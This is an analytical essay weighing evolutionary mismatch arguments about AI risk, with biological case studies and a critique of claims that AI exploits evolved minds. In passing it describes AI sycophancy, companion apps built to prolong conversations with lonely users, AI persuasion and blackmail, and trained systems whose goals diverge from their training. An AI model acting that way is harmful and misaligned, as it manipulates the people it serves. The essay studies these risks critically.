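# How much weight evolutionary mismatch arguments deserve in reasoning about AI risk

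## What an evolutionary mismatch is

An evolutionary mismatch is a harm that arises because a trait evolved in one environment and now operates in another. Biologists and medical researchers use the idea to explain some cases of obesity, diabetes and short-sightedness, and psychologists have applied it to social media, office work and online dating. In the last few years, some of them have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). In its simplest form, their argument is that people cope badly with machines that talk, advise and flatter because human minds evolved in a world without them.

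The idea of evolutionary mismatch is decades older than the term. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, trace it at least to 1922, when William Ogburn proposed a "Theory of the Cave Man in the Modern City" to explain poor mental health. The term "mismatch" came in 1988, in a paper on the chronic diseases of modern life.

### Natural selection and its delays

The members of any population differ, and offspring inherit some of those differences. When an inherited trait helps individuals survive or reproduce, they leave more offspring than those without it, and the trait becomes common over many generations. This process is natural selection, and a trait that spread this way is an adaptation.

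Adult milk digestion is a fairly recent example in humans. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after infancy. In some human populations that kept dairy animals, adults who retained the ability had an extra source of food, and the ability spread. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), this happened at least twice, in Europe and in Africa, through different genetic changes.

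Birds on remote islands often show no fear of mammals. Fearlessness may once have left them more time for feeding and breeding, or the fear may simply have decayed through chance mutations because there were no predators to kill the careless birds. Either way, the birds are in trouble when predators arrive. For this reason, Lloyd and colleagues require only that the trait evolved in the earlier environment, not that it was useful there.

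Selection works through births and deaths, so it takes generations, while an environment can change within one lifetime. Adaptive lag is the delay between the change and the evolution of traits that suit it. Its length depends on how strongly the new conditions affect survival and reproduction, how heritable the trait is, and whether better variants exist in the population. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) dates the start of present-day human mismatch to about 10,000 years ago, when farming began to replace the hunter-gatherer life that had filled about 99 percent of human history. That is long enough for some genetic change, such as the spread of the ability to digest milk in adulthood, but the last few decades are too short.

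Sometimes the lag never ends. RuBisCO, the enzyme that plants and many microbes use to turn carbon dioxide into living matter, evolved when the air held almost no oxygen. Oxygen causes a harmful side reaction in the enzyme. Billions of years later, these organisms still depend on it, and they have evolved other traits that limit the damage.

### The three parts of a mismatch

Lloyd and colleagues break every mismatch claim into a trait, the ancestral environment where it evolved (E1), and the novel environment where it does harm (E2). The interaction between the trait and E2 must cause the harm, and the trait must not have caused that harm in E1.

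E1 differs from trait to trait. Some genes that affect human appetite are so old that nematode worms carry them too, while adult milk digestion evolved after people began to keep herds. Bourrat and Griffiths describe E1 as a weighted average of the conditions that a population met while the trait was evolving, rather than a single place or date. "The Stone Age" or "the savannah" is therefore a poor description of E1 unless it comes with an account of which features of that life mattered to the trait.

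Sea turtle hatchlings are the standard example, and probably the clearest. They emerge from nests on the beach, mostly at night, and have to reach the sea quickly. On a natural beach, the horizon over the water is brighter than the land, and the dunes behind the beach form dark shapes. Hatchlings crawl toward the brightness and away from the dark shapes. In E1 this response took them to the water. In E2 houses, hotels and street lamps light up the land behind the beach, and the same response sends hatchlings inland, where they die of exhaustion, dehydration or predation.

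McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, examined 1,048 nests from which hatchlings emerged on a built-up stretch of the Florida coast between 2018 and 2023. They counted 377 nests (36 percent) as disoriented, meaning that the tracks of at least five hatchlings strayed. In those nests, an average of 54 percent of the emerging hatchlings strayed, and only 39 percent of the strays reached the water. Disorientation was more common on nights with less moonlight, as one would expect if artificial light is the cause, because a bright moon reduces the contrast between the lamps and the sea.

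Selection against the trait is very strong here, but it may not save the turtles. They can take decades to mature, and Lloyd and colleagues point out that a population may die out before it adapts. People can change E2 much faster by shielding the lamps or fitting amber ones, which attract hatchlings less but still mislead some.

The human taste for sweetness is the example nearly every author uses. Sweetness is a sign of calories and also of safety, since, as *The Human Sweet Tooth* notes, sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous. Even newborns respond to it with pleased expressions. Li and colleagues describe the trait as a simple rule to prefer the sweetest food available. In E1 the sweetest foods were fruit, yams and honey, which provided energy and vitamins. Because the sweetest foods in E2 are soft drinks and confectionery, a person following the same rule gets far more sugar than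 the body can handle well and little else. In Britain only 9 percent of children and 19 percent of adults keep within the recommended limit for free sugars, according to *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*.

This explanation is less well supported than the one about turtles. If the taste for sweetness drives obesity, then people with a stronger taste for it should tend to be heavier, or at least to eat more sugar. *Declining trends in sweetness of the diet in the United Kingdom* reports that neither link is strong, and that the British diet became less sweet over a decade in which body weight generally rose.

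Bourrat and Griffiths describe a rival mismatch hypothesis in which sweetness plays no special part. On this account, many animals, including humans, keep eating until they have had a fixed amount of protein. If protein falls from 14 percent of the energy in the diet to 12.5 percent, a person must eat about 14 percent more fat and carbohydrate to get the same amount of protein. Such protein-poor food was rare in E1 and is now widespread. Both hypotheses start from the same E2 and the same harm, but they attribute the harm to different traits and would call for different remedies. Even in the best-known human case, then, it is easier to see that modern food does harm than to say which evolved trait is responsible.

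### How a new environment does harm

Li and colleagues treat an evolved psychological trait as a mechanism with an input (a cue from the surroundings), a rule, and an output (a feeling or an action). In a mismatch, the rule stays the same, and the problem comes from a change in the cues or in the results of the action.

A mismatch can arise when the modern environment lacks a cue that the body evolved to rely on. The human immune system evolved in bodies that usually harboured parasitic worms, and the worms helped to regulate it. Modern hygiene has removed them from industrialised countries, and Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, cites research linking their absence to inflammatory conditions such as multiple sclerosis. Short-sightedness may have a similar origin. Children's eyes evolved to develop outdoors, among moving objects at many distances, but now develop largely indoors in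 front of pages and screens.

An artificial cue may also trigger a response more strongly than the original cue does. Li and colleagues call this a hijacked response, and sweets are one example. The exaggerated cue is called a supernormal stimulus, a concept that goes back to the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on gulls. A newly hatched gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, which prompts the parent to regurgitate food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck reported that chicks peck even more at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, even though it looks very little like a gull. According to the University of Groningen museum page *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's pupil Gerard Baerends replaced real gull eggs with about two hundred fakes, and the gulls went to great lengths to retrieve a giant egg with rounded edges.

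Exaggerating a natural feature does not always overpower an animal, though people who write about technology often use this concept as if it did. Baerends's gulls responded to the size and shape of eggs but hardly at all to colour or spots, and they ignored flat eggs. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports a test in which researchers played the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to barn swallows, expecting the parents to bring more food. The parents did not bring more, and the males brought less.

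Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, found that chicks at first peck at a wide range of objects but quickly adjust with experience. She also found little support for Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that the striped rod's appeal reflects the angle at which a crouching chick first sees its parent's bill. The rod's appeal may instead come from the chicks' innate food preferences, or it may be a by-product of how their nervous system works. The effect is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict which exaggerations will produce it, and in at least some animals it fades with experience.

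Where biologists know the exact cue, they can often undo the harm. Some aquatic insects find water by the polarised light it reflects. Solar panels polarise light more strongly than water does, so the insects prefer the panels to ponds and lay their eggs on them. Lloyd and colleagues describe a research team that made the panels between 10 and 26 times less attractive to the insects by adding white, non-polarising borders.

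In other cases the cues have changed little, but the response to them no longer helps. Li and colleagues give the example of leadership. When leading meant going first in a hunt or a fight, it made sense to follow tall, strong men. People still tend to favor such candidates for desk jobs, where height doesn't help.

### Mismatches that evolution does not explain

Two other phenomena go by the name of mismatch, and arguments about modern life often run them together with the evolutionary kind.

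In a developmental mismatch, the conditions of a person's early life differ from those of adulthood. The Netherlands suffered a seven-month famine toward the end of the Second World War. Children who were in the womb at the time went on to have more diet-related disease than those born earlier or later. A leading explanation is that a fetus adjusts its metabolism to the food supply it detects through its mother, so these children were prepared for scarcity but grew up with plenty.

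Bourrat and Griffiths show how this differs from an evolutionary mismatch by comparing two explanations of type 2 diabetes. Under the "thrifty genotype" hypothesis, the disease results from genes that evolved under an ancestral diet, while under the "thrifty phenotype" hypothesis, it results from the body preparing before birth for a poor food supply. They add that some developmental errors can occur without a novel environment. A water flea grows armour when it detects chemical traces of predators, but sometimes the predators never come and the flea has wasted its resources. This happens even in the kind of pond where the response evolved, because any rule for guessing the future is sometimes wrong. The two kinds of mismatch can also combine when a new environment breaks the link between an early cue and later conditions, making such errors common.

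It is uncertain how far early experience leaves people mismatched to adult life. In *Two Different Mismatches*, Hoogland and Ploeger (2022) judge the evidence from animal experiments strong and the human evidence mixed.

A cultural mismatch involves customs and institutions, which people pass on by teaching and imitation. Lloyd and colleagues take their example from the political scientist Robert Putnam. When Italy handed power to its regions in the 1970s, the northern regions governed themselves much better than the southern ones. Putnam connected this with forms of social organisation about a thousand years old: guilds of equals in the north and a hierarchy in the south, where people competed for their superiors' favour.

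The distinction between learned and inherited dispositions matters for AI. Someone might learn at school that fluent prose is the mark of a careful author. That lesson is unreliable once a program can write fluently about anything, but schools can teach a different one. A mismatch argument based on evolution requires an inherited disposition, which might be much harder to change.

### Novelty and harm

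A trait may work as well in a new environment as it did in the old one, or better. Lloyd and colleagues exclude such cases from the definition of mismatch. Hacker, Smith and Graham (2023) observe in *Inter-species stimulus enhancement* that herring gulls, which Tinbergen studied, are among the few species that thrive in human-made landscapes. The gulls even use people's behaviour to choose which food to peck at.

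The philosopher Nathan Cofnas takes the opposite line and counts as a mismatch any change that stops a trait from doing what it evolved to do. On his view, mice in a house without cats are mismatched, since their means of escaping cats have nothing to do. Bourrat and Griffiths reply that this makes the concept useless to medicine, which wants to explain why organisms do badly, and these mice are doing well. Li and colleagues are closer to Cofnas here than to Lloyd: they do not require proof of harm before they call a changed input a mismatch. The word means a harm throughout what follows here, because a claim about risk has no use for a mismatch that hurts nobody. (What makes an environment novel in the first place is a separate dispute.)

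Lim, Yong and Tan argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Fundamental Motives, and Evolutionary Mismatch* (2025) that some features of AI fit evolved motives and help people find partners, work and status, while others misfire. All of these uses of AI are new to human evolution, so newness cannot distinguish the good ones from the bad.

Biologists usually take harm to mean lower fitness, that is, fewer surviving offspring on average, while most other people take it to mean lower welfare, such as illness, misery, or the loss of something they value. The two coincide for turtles, because a hatchling's death ends both its welfare and its chance to reproduce, but they often differ for people. Li and colleagues point to contraception, which lowers reproduction but gives many people what they want, and to nepotism, which may help spread a family's genes while damaging the firm. Bourrat and Griffiths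 maintain that evolutionary medicine consistently measures mismatch by fitness. Lloyd and colleagues also allow welfare as a measure, because a disease of old age can be worth curing even if it doesn't reduce the number of children a person has.

Mismatch claims about AI nearly always concern welfare rather than reproduction. The harms Lim and colleagues list are stress, poorer mental health, fraud and political unrest. A man who loses his savings to a scammer with a computer-generated face is harmed even if he has as many children as he would have had otherwise.

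Counting such losses is reasonable, but it makes the claim harder to establish. Evolutionary biology measures fitness, not welfare, so the standard of harm has to come from somewhere else. Selection also never acted on welfare as such. Li and colleagues note that anxiety can come from a mechanism that is working properly. Anxiety presumably made people miserable in E1 too. Someone who blames an evolutionary mismatch for the distress of people who use AI therefore has to show that the new environment made the distress worse, and that an evolved trait is the reason.

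## The argument that evolved minds cannot cope with AI

People who say that human minds cannot cope with AI because they evolved without it rarely spell out the steps. The claim tends to appear in a sentence or two near the start of an essay, as background to something else. In full it needs five premises:

1. A specified mental trait evolved in its ancestral environment (E1).
2. AI presents people with inputs that were absent from E1.
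3. The trait responds to these inputs wrongly.
4. Learning, culture and institutions will not correct the error in time.
5. The resulting harm is large.

Together they support the conclusion that AI influence poses a serious risk because of how human minds evolved. AI influence here means any effect of an AI system on what people believe, feel, want or do.

*Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area* (Steinhardt, 2026) recounts a fraud against the engineering firm Arup that shows how the premises fit together. Scammers used live computer-generated video to pose as the chief financial officer and other colleagues on a call, and convinced a finance employee to send them $25.6 million in 15 transactions. People recognise each other by face and voice, as many other primates do, so the ability is presumably old. In E1, someone with a familiar face and voice was almost always the person they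 appeared to be. The software made face and voice unreliable evidence of identity, and the employee's trust in them led to a large loss.

The argument is weaker on whether the harm can be corrected. To stop the next fraud, a company can require its staff to ring the executive back on a known number before they pay. This would reduce the harm without changing how people evolved to see faces, much as shielding the lamps behind a beach protects turtle hatchlings without changing how they respond to light.

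Most people who use the argument focus on showing that AI is new and that someone has been harmed, and they tend to assume the rest. Few define a trait narrowly enough for anyone to investigate its origin, and hardly any argue that people will fail to adjust. Many recommend a remedy, which makes sense only if people can adjust.

### Versions that appeal to evolution

One of the boldest versions is an online forum post addressed to people who work on AI safety. It describes the human brain as "a kludge of spaghetti code", meaning a clumsy fix made of code too tangled to follow, running outside its intended environment. The post argues that the brain, like any such program, must have security holes, and that whoever gathers enough data on human behaviour will find them. Social media companies already record how billions of people scroll and click, and they can run algorithms that try many ways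 of influencing people and keep whatever works. The post advises readers to cover their webcams and to stop sleeping next to their phones.

This argument conflates evolutionary mismatch with flaws in how evolution builds minds. A tangled design would have weak points in any environment, including the one where it evolved. The author even extends the claim to intelligent aliens made of tentacles or crystals, on the grounds that any evolved mind would be a similar mess. The author also names no trait, saying only that "there's probably something somewhere" in the brain to exploit.

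The post's author forecasts that manipulation will become ten times as effective every four years. That is about 78 percent a year, or more than 300-fold over the decade the author has in mind. The author gives no measurements to support the figure and no unit for it. If effectiveness means the share of people a message persuades, a message that works on 5 percent of them would work on 50 percent after four years and then have no room for another tenfold rise. If it means the cost of persuading one person, the trend could last longer, but the forecast would then be about prices. The author also expects the work to happen in secret, with few people noticing, so a lack of visible results would not count against the forecast. The one technique the author names supposedly works on people who aren't already aware of it, in which case telling them about it is a defence.

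Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, has taken the argument to a much larger audience. *Humane*, his talk launching the centre's agenda, blames addiction, polarisation and election manipulation on a problem that the biologist E. O. Wilson summed up in 2009: humanity has "Paleolithic emotions, Medieval institutions, and Godlike technology". Of these, only the emotions are an evolutionary mismatch. The outdated institutions are a cultural one, and people can reform them without waiting for natural selection.

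Harris does give more specific examples, such as apps that reward users unpredictably, as slot machines do, "streaks" that make people feel they owe a friend a reply, and the craving for followers and likes. *Our Brains Are No Match for Our Technology* (Harris, 2019), a newspaper essay, adds that people enjoy information that confirms what they already believe. These are reasonable candidates for the trait, but Harris doesn't explain how any of them evolved, and "Paleolithic" covers some three million years.

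He says he first learned about such weaknesses as a child, when he practised magic. The example works against him, because a conjuror can misdirect an audience with two hands and a pebble, neither of which would have looked strange in E1. If attention fails there, its weakness does not come from a new environment. His account of YouTube has the same gap. He describes a system that builds a model of each viewer from past clicks, tests videos on the model and picks whichever will hold the viewer longest. That explains how a company might out-predict its users, but the explanation would apply whatever kind of minds they had.

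Harris is more hopeful about correcting the problem than his slogans suggest. He calls the situation "checkmate on humanity" but spends much of the talk on remedies. He thinks turning a phone's screen grey is about as useful as banning straws to stop climate change, but that better design and different business incentives would work. Wilson was hopeful too. His line comes from his answer to the journalist Robert Krulwich, who asked whether humanity would solve the crises of the next hundred years. The answer began "Yes, if we are honest and smart".

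Harris makes his best case that correction is slow in a 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *The Complexity of Technology's Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*, which does not discuss evolved minds. He argues that technology's effects grow more complex much faster than institutions and culture grow wiser. His example is the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration set up and then disbanded after critics on social media called it a Ministry of Truth. He says social media reward the most cynical reading of any official act and so weaken the institutions that would have to regulate them.

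On the podcast The Great Simplification in March 2026, Harris pointed to some success, counting 35 American states with some form of phone-free school policy and several countries that had moved to keep children under 15 or 16 off social media. He mentioned "paleolithic brains" only once, to say that people could work with them by building different institutions. Harris dates his alarm about social media to 2013, so by his account the correction took more than a decade and is still partial. Whether a similar delay would be too long for AI depends on how quickly the harm grows, and the history of the human mind is little help in predicting that.

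His position is therefore that the harm will be large unless people change how companies build and sell technology. That is a good reason to act, but not a prediction that people will fail to make the change.

Other versions are vaguer about the trait. Mishra (2025), in *Hardwired for Connection*, writes that human brains are "simply not equipped" for modern AI interactions. His example is a woman who spent more than 20 hours a week with a ChatGPT companion, and 56 hours in one week. Her case shows how absorbing a companion can be for one person, but not how common this response is or what causes it. The blog post *Falling In Love With AI* (2026) treats the brain as a set of evolved algorithms that AI can "hack". The AI governance paper *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) treats the trait as human cognition as a whole, which supposedly developed where feedback was gradual and consequences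 were tangible. But some feedback was immediate, since a hunter who misjudged a buffalo could be injured on the spot. The paper's remedy is to strengthen people's capacity for oversight, which it calls a "conscious adaptation", so here too the author expects people to adjust.

Some researchers do name a trait. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) describes a standard account of why people talk about chatbots as if they knew or wanted things. On this account, humans evolved to detect agents and mistakenly detect them in software. People keep talking this way even when they know that the system has no inner life, which is some evidence that knowledge alone does not stop the response. But this way of talking may be harmless, as when a driver says that the car refuses to start but still takes it to a mechanic.

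Attachment theory holds that stress activates an innate system that makes people seek out a protective figure. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) draws on this theory to predict that AI companions will trigger this system, and the one that makes people care for others, with unusual force, which would make a companion something like a supernormal stimulus. This prediction is specific enough to test. The Future of Life Institute's *How AI Hacks Your Brain's Attachment System*, a podcast episode with the researcher Zak Stein, also discusses attachment. But a strong response is not necessarily harmful. People also form attachments to pets and celebrities, often without coming to any harm. In arguments about beliefs, the trait usually cited is epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people apply to what others tell them, which fluent AI might get past.

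Academic interest is growing, and some academics take much of the argument for granted. *Stone Age Minds in the Age of AI*, a call for papers from the publisher Frontiers, describes AI systems as interacting with people in ways that "tap into, exploit, or confuse" evolved mechanisms. Lim and colleagues are more careful, counting good matches as well as bad ones.

### Warnings that leave evolution out

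Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024) never mention evolution in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, although the title sounds like a mismatch claim. They contrast generative AI, which can produce endless material to suit each user, with novels, television and social media, which all depend on what people can produce. AI also tends toward sycophancy, reflecting back whatever the user wants to find in it. They worry that someone who gets used to affection without any give and take may lose the ability to deal with people who have wishes of their own.

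Most of their evidence is about how people use AI. In a million ChatGPT conversation logs, they found that sexual role-play was the second most common purpose. This shows that there is demand for it, but not that it is addictive or harmful.

One could add the evolutionary premise that the desire for love is an adaptation, and Mahari and Pataranutaporn do say that this desire is hard to modify. But their argument would be the same if the desire came from upbringing, because they worry about a company with a reason to exploit it. They therefore suggest a tax on engagement with AI and design rules that make companions a poorer substitute for people, and they think the best solution would address loneliness and boredom. When Pataranutaporn later appeared on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology (2025), the hosts called humans "inherently relational beings" in their summary, but they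 blamed design choices and said that companies could make better ones.

Steinhardt's case for cognitive security does not seem to rely on evolution either. He defines it as people's ability to keep control of their beliefs and actions. He expects AI to threaten it through persuasion, conversations that loosen people's grip on reality, blackmail and convincing falsehoods. Part of his reasoning is about the AI systems themselves and how much they converse. By his arithmetic, 2.5 billion messages of ten words each contain as many words as one person speaks in about 4,500 years. He also points to incentives, since governments want control, developers want engagement and advertisers want sales.

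Steinhardt thinks many, though not all, of the current victims were already vulnerable, such as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. He expects the danger to spread to more people as AI improves, and in the worst case to everyone. This is a claim about what AI will be able to do, whereas a mismatch argument has to identify a feature of the human mind that leaves it exposed. A reader of his post commented that people have not had time to develop defences against AI. That sounds closer to a mismatch argument, but the defences could be habits and rules that people pick up in a few years.

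### Exploitable minds and badly trained ones

People might be exploitable whatever their evolutionary history. One participant in an online debate about superhuman persuasion argued for this by noting that some salespeople, politicians and cult leaders can win over certain listeners by talk alone. None of them can persuade everyone, but most people are susceptible to at least one such persuader. An AI that combined all their skills and used the right one on each listener would persuade more people than any human can, using only methods that humans have already used.

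How much this adds depends on whether the persuaders win over different people. Suppose ten of them can each convince 10 percent of an audience. If they never convince the same person, an AI that combined their methods could convince everybody. If their successes are independent, it could convince about 65 percent. If all ten succeed with the same gullible tenth, combining them gains nothing. The AI would also have to work out which approach suits which listener. Some of a cult leader's power probably comes from the surrounding group, which a chatbot may not have.

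Another participant objected that developers have no scalable way to measure how persuasive an answer was, so they cannot train a model to be more persuasive. This may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, since researchers have measured attitude changes in experiments with tens of thousands of people. A separate forum post on "persuasion tools" points out that human propagandists learn from slow and noisy feedback, while an AI could learn from millions of conversations with similar people. Its author still expects gradual progress, with defences improving alongside it, a far milder forecast than tenfold growth every four years.

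None of this requires a changed environment. A mind designed for exactly the conditions it lives in might still lose an argument to an opponent with more data and practice, just as a good chess player loses to a better one. Blackmail, which some people count as superhuman persuasion, does not even require the victim to make an error, because someone who pays to protect a secret can understand the threat perfectly well.

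So if the mismatch argument fails, the argument from combined persuaders may still succeed, and someone who rejects the first has not yet shown that people are safe. Evidence of AI persuasion, in turn, does not by itself favour the mismatch argument, because both lead one to expect it. (The claim that evolved minds cannot perceive the danger from AI is different again, since it concerns people's judgement about AI and not its influence on them.)

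Writers on AI safety also use human evolution as an analogy for how AI training can go wrong. Natural selection favoured traits that led to more offspring, but humans did not come to want offspring above everything else, as their use of contraception shows. Developers train an AI system in a loosely similar way, by repeatedly adjusting it toward behaviour that scores well. The system may end up with goals that went along with high scores during training but lead to different behaviour when conditions change. In this analogy the AI takes the place of the humans, and the worry is what it will want, so the analogy could hold even if people were immune to every kind of manipulation. An AI can also exploit an evolved weakness while pursuing exactly the goal its developer gave it. For example, a companion app built to prolong conversations may keep a lonely user talking all night.

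## The evidence a mismatch claim needs

Showing that a harm is an evolutionary mismatch takes evidence about a trait, its past, and how it produces the harm. A lonely person who talks to a companion app all night may come to harm, but that harm and the app's newness are not enough to show a mismatch. Biologists have drawn up two useful lists of what to look for, one for any species and one for human diseases.

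### Two checklists

Lloyd and colleagues drafted the first list in 2012, as part of a project that brought together more than 40 scientists. They wanted to answer the complaint that mismatch explanations are just-so stories, or untested tales about the past. Their requirements come down to six questions:

1. Which population evolved in E1 and now lives in E2?
2. Which trait is responsible?
3. How do offspring inherit the trait?
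4. How did it affect survival and reproduction in E1?
5. What harm does it do in E2, and which feature of E2 is to blame?
6. By what mechanism does the trait produce its effects in each environment?

Lloyd and colleagues treat confirmation as a matter of degree, so we can take a claim seriously without complete answers to all six questions. A claim is suggestive if it names a population and a trait and comes with some evidence of present harm, and each further answer strengthens it.

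The question about inheritance is easier than it looks, because selection almost certainly shaped any complex trait that an animal cannot reproduce without. Darwin argued for natural selection without knowing how inheritance worked. Measuring heritability, the share of the differences between individuals that comes from inherited differences, adds little. Strong selection can spread a trait until every individual has it, which leaves no inherited differences to measure.

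The population and the trait can be harder to specify. With heart disease, the population might be the small group of people who left Africa about 60,000 years ago, or the inhabitants of one region who have eaten a particular diet for 3,000 years. The trait has to be some older feature of the human body that leads to clogged arteries under modern conditions. It can't be the disease itself, because clogged arteries may hardly have existed in E1.

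Lea, Clark and colleagues (2023) set three tests for a mismatch claim in *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*. The condition must be more common or more severe in the novel environment than in the ancestral one. An identified feature of the environment must account for the difference. A mechanism in the body must connect that feature to the condition. The second test is needed because societies differ in many ways at once. People who eat little processed food often also have poor sanitation, few doctors and a different mix of ages, and any of these could affect how much disease a researcher finds.

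Even a mismatch claim that passed every test on both lists would establish only the first three premises of the argument about AI. The other two, about correction and the size of the harm, need separate evidence.

### Insects on solar panels

Aquatic insects that mistake solar panels for water are probably the best-documented mismatch. Sunlight vibrates in every direction at right angles to its path, but after it reflects off a smooth, dark surface such as a pond or a solar panel, much of it vibrates horizontally. More than 300 species of aquatic insect are attracted to this polarised light when they look for water.

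Researchers measure polarisation by photographing a surface through a filter turned to several angles and calculating how strongly each point polarises the light. *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects* (Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues, 2026) gives figures of roughly 30 to 80 percent for natural water and 95 to 100 percent for some artificial surfaces. In E1, strong polarisation was a good sign, because deep, calm water polarises light more strongly than shallow or rippled water. This would explain the insects' preference for panels.

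Fritz, Horváth and colleagues (2020) explain in *Bioreplicated coatings for photovoltaic solar panels nearly eliminate light pollution* that eggs laid on a panel dry out. Rain and dew can't save them, because the larvae need months or years in water or mud.

Choice experiments greatly strengthen this explanation, which was already plausible and supported by good measurements. In work published in 2010, a team led by Gábor Horváth set out surfaces that reflected light differently and counted the insects that came to each. According to Enviweb's *Reducing the potential 'ecological trap' of solar panels*, mayflies landed 6.9 times as often on solar cells with black frames as on cells with white ones. The team then compared a plain shiny black surface with one divided into sections by white strips. The plain surface caught 16.7 times as many mayflies per square metre, 26.5 times as many caddis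 flies and 10.3 times as many long-legged flies.

The 10- to 26-fold drop that Lloyd and colleagues report for solar panels comes from these black test surfaces. The effect was smaller with actual panels, where a plain black panel attracted 2.7 to 8.7 times as many insects as one with a white grid, depending on the kind of insect. The grid reduced the panel's performance by an estimated 1.8 percent.

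These experiments are persuasive because they change the cue and leave almost everything else the same. If the insects came for warmth, or flew by accident into any large object near the water, a few white lines should make little difference. The other requirements are also easy to meet. Aquatic insects must find water to reproduce, so selection must have shaped how they find it. Ponds and rivers still exist, so biologists can observe the trait in E1 today.

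Even here, the mechanism is not fully settled. Lloyd and colleagues infer that the insects evolved to look for large bodies of water and so ignore small patches with pale borders. Forgan and colleagues tested this on a riverbank in Virginia with black trays of oil, which trap any insect that touches down. On some trays, white lines divided the black surface into separate pieces. On others, white lines with the same total area left it in one piece. About two-thirds of the 810 flies they caught were long-legged flies, and for these the division made no difference. Their catch depended on how much of the tray was white, and covering 2.2 percent of it cut the catch by 58 percent. Division did affect the catch of other aquatic flies, but lowered it at one line width and raised it at another.

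Anyone who wants to fix the problem needs to know the details. Fritz and colleagues describe an anti-reflective glass that made panels less attractive to horseflies but far more attractive to certain mayflies, perhaps because it looked like calm water to them.

Not every aquatic insect is attracted to polarised light, either. Sandoval-Granillo, Ensaldo-Cárdenas and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies*, put four kinds of tray beside streams and pools in western Mexico: strongly and weakly polarising ones, each with and without water. Some species preferred the polarising trays, others went by the water itself or by colour, and most of the species living at each site were not drawn to the trays. The insects behaved much the same in a nature reserve as in a town full of cars, whose dark paint also polarises light, so the experiment gave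 little sign that such surfaces had begun to select for warier insects. It is a limited test of harm, however, because 130 of the 136 insects were males, which don't lay eggs.

There is also no reliable estimate of the total harm from this mismatch, although it is the best supported in the literature and has a cheap partial remedy. The 2010 experiments measured attraction, not lost offspring, and Forgan and colleagues call the effect on insect populations unclear.

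### Human cases

Skin colour comes closest to this standard. Dark skin evolved under the constant strong sun near the equator. Skin needs sunlight to make vitamin D, so dark-skinned people who move to places with weaker sun may make too little of it. The trait, the environmental variable and the mechanism are all well understood, and researchers can still study the equatorial sun. Lloyd and colleagues call this a clear mismatch, and people can correct it with vitamin D pills.

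Heart disease is more complicated. Lea and colleagues report that people who live by hunting, gathering, herding or small-scale farming have remarkably little of it. Their blood pressure and cholesterol also rise very little with age, which counts against the idea that heart disease is just a result of living longer. When members of these societies move into towns or a market economy, their health changes too. Differences within one society are less likely to be genetic than differences between, say, Bolivian villagers and Americans.

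Physical activity is the leading candidate for the second test. People in subsistence societies get 5 to 10 times as much as adults in industrialised countries. The Hadza of Tanzania average 944 minutes of moderate or vigorous activity a week and the Tsimane of Bolivia 924, which is more than two hours a day. A pooled study of 661,137 adults in the United States and Europe found lower death rates among people who exercised more, and Lea and colleagues conclude that the few who are as active as the Hadza have similarly low rates of heart disease. Healthy people find it easier to exercise, so good health may explain some of this link. But activity also keeps arteries elastic and reduces inflammation, which could protect the heart.

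Activity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since these societies also differ from industrialised ones in diet and in how people live together. No living population is ancestral, as Lea and colleagues stress, and they use these groups only as the best available stand-in. Still, the mismatch claim about heart disease does well on the first two tests and reasonably well on the third.

For genetic evidence of a mismatch, Lea and colleagues would like to see a gene variant that past selection favoured, that was beneficial or at least harmless in the old environment, and that causes disease in the new one. They find only a handful of clear cases. In one, certain variants of the gene *APOL1* protect against trypanosomes, the parasites that cause sleeping sickness, and became common in parts of Africa. African Americans inherited these variants, and in the United States, where there is no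 sleeping sickness, carriers have a higher risk of kidney disease.

The evidence about the ancestral environment is unusually strong here, because the gene, its benefit and the pathogen it protects against are all known. The evidence about the novel environment is less certain. If carriers in West Africa run some of the same risk to their kidneys, then the variants always did some harm, and the move to America only removed the benefit. The case would then not fit the definition of mismatch that requires the trait not to have caused the harm in E1. To find out, researchers have to compare carriers with non-carriers in both places.

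Another variant, in the gene *CREBRF*, shows how hard it can be even to say whether a variant is harmful. It is found in Samoans, bears signs of past selection, and makes cells store more fat and use less energy, so it looks like the "thrifty genotype" that biologists had long predicted. It raises the risk of obesity 1.3-fold but lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes 1.6-fold, even though the thrifty genotype was supposed to explain that disease.

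For ultra-processed food, which factories make largely from refined ingredients and additives, the evidence of present harm is by contrast experimental, while the evidence about ancestry is thin. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health published a trial in which 20 adults lived in a clinic for four weeks. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on a minimally processed one, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The meals offered were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained about 0.9 kilograms. They lost about the same amount on the minimally processed diet.

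Later trials found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Hamano and colleagues (2024) found a bigger difference, about 800 calories a day, in nine overweight Japanese men who spent a week on each diet. Dicken and colleagues (2025) had 55 adults in England follow each diet for eight weeks at home. Both diets met national guidelines for healthy eating. People lost weight on both, but about twice as much on the minimally processed one.

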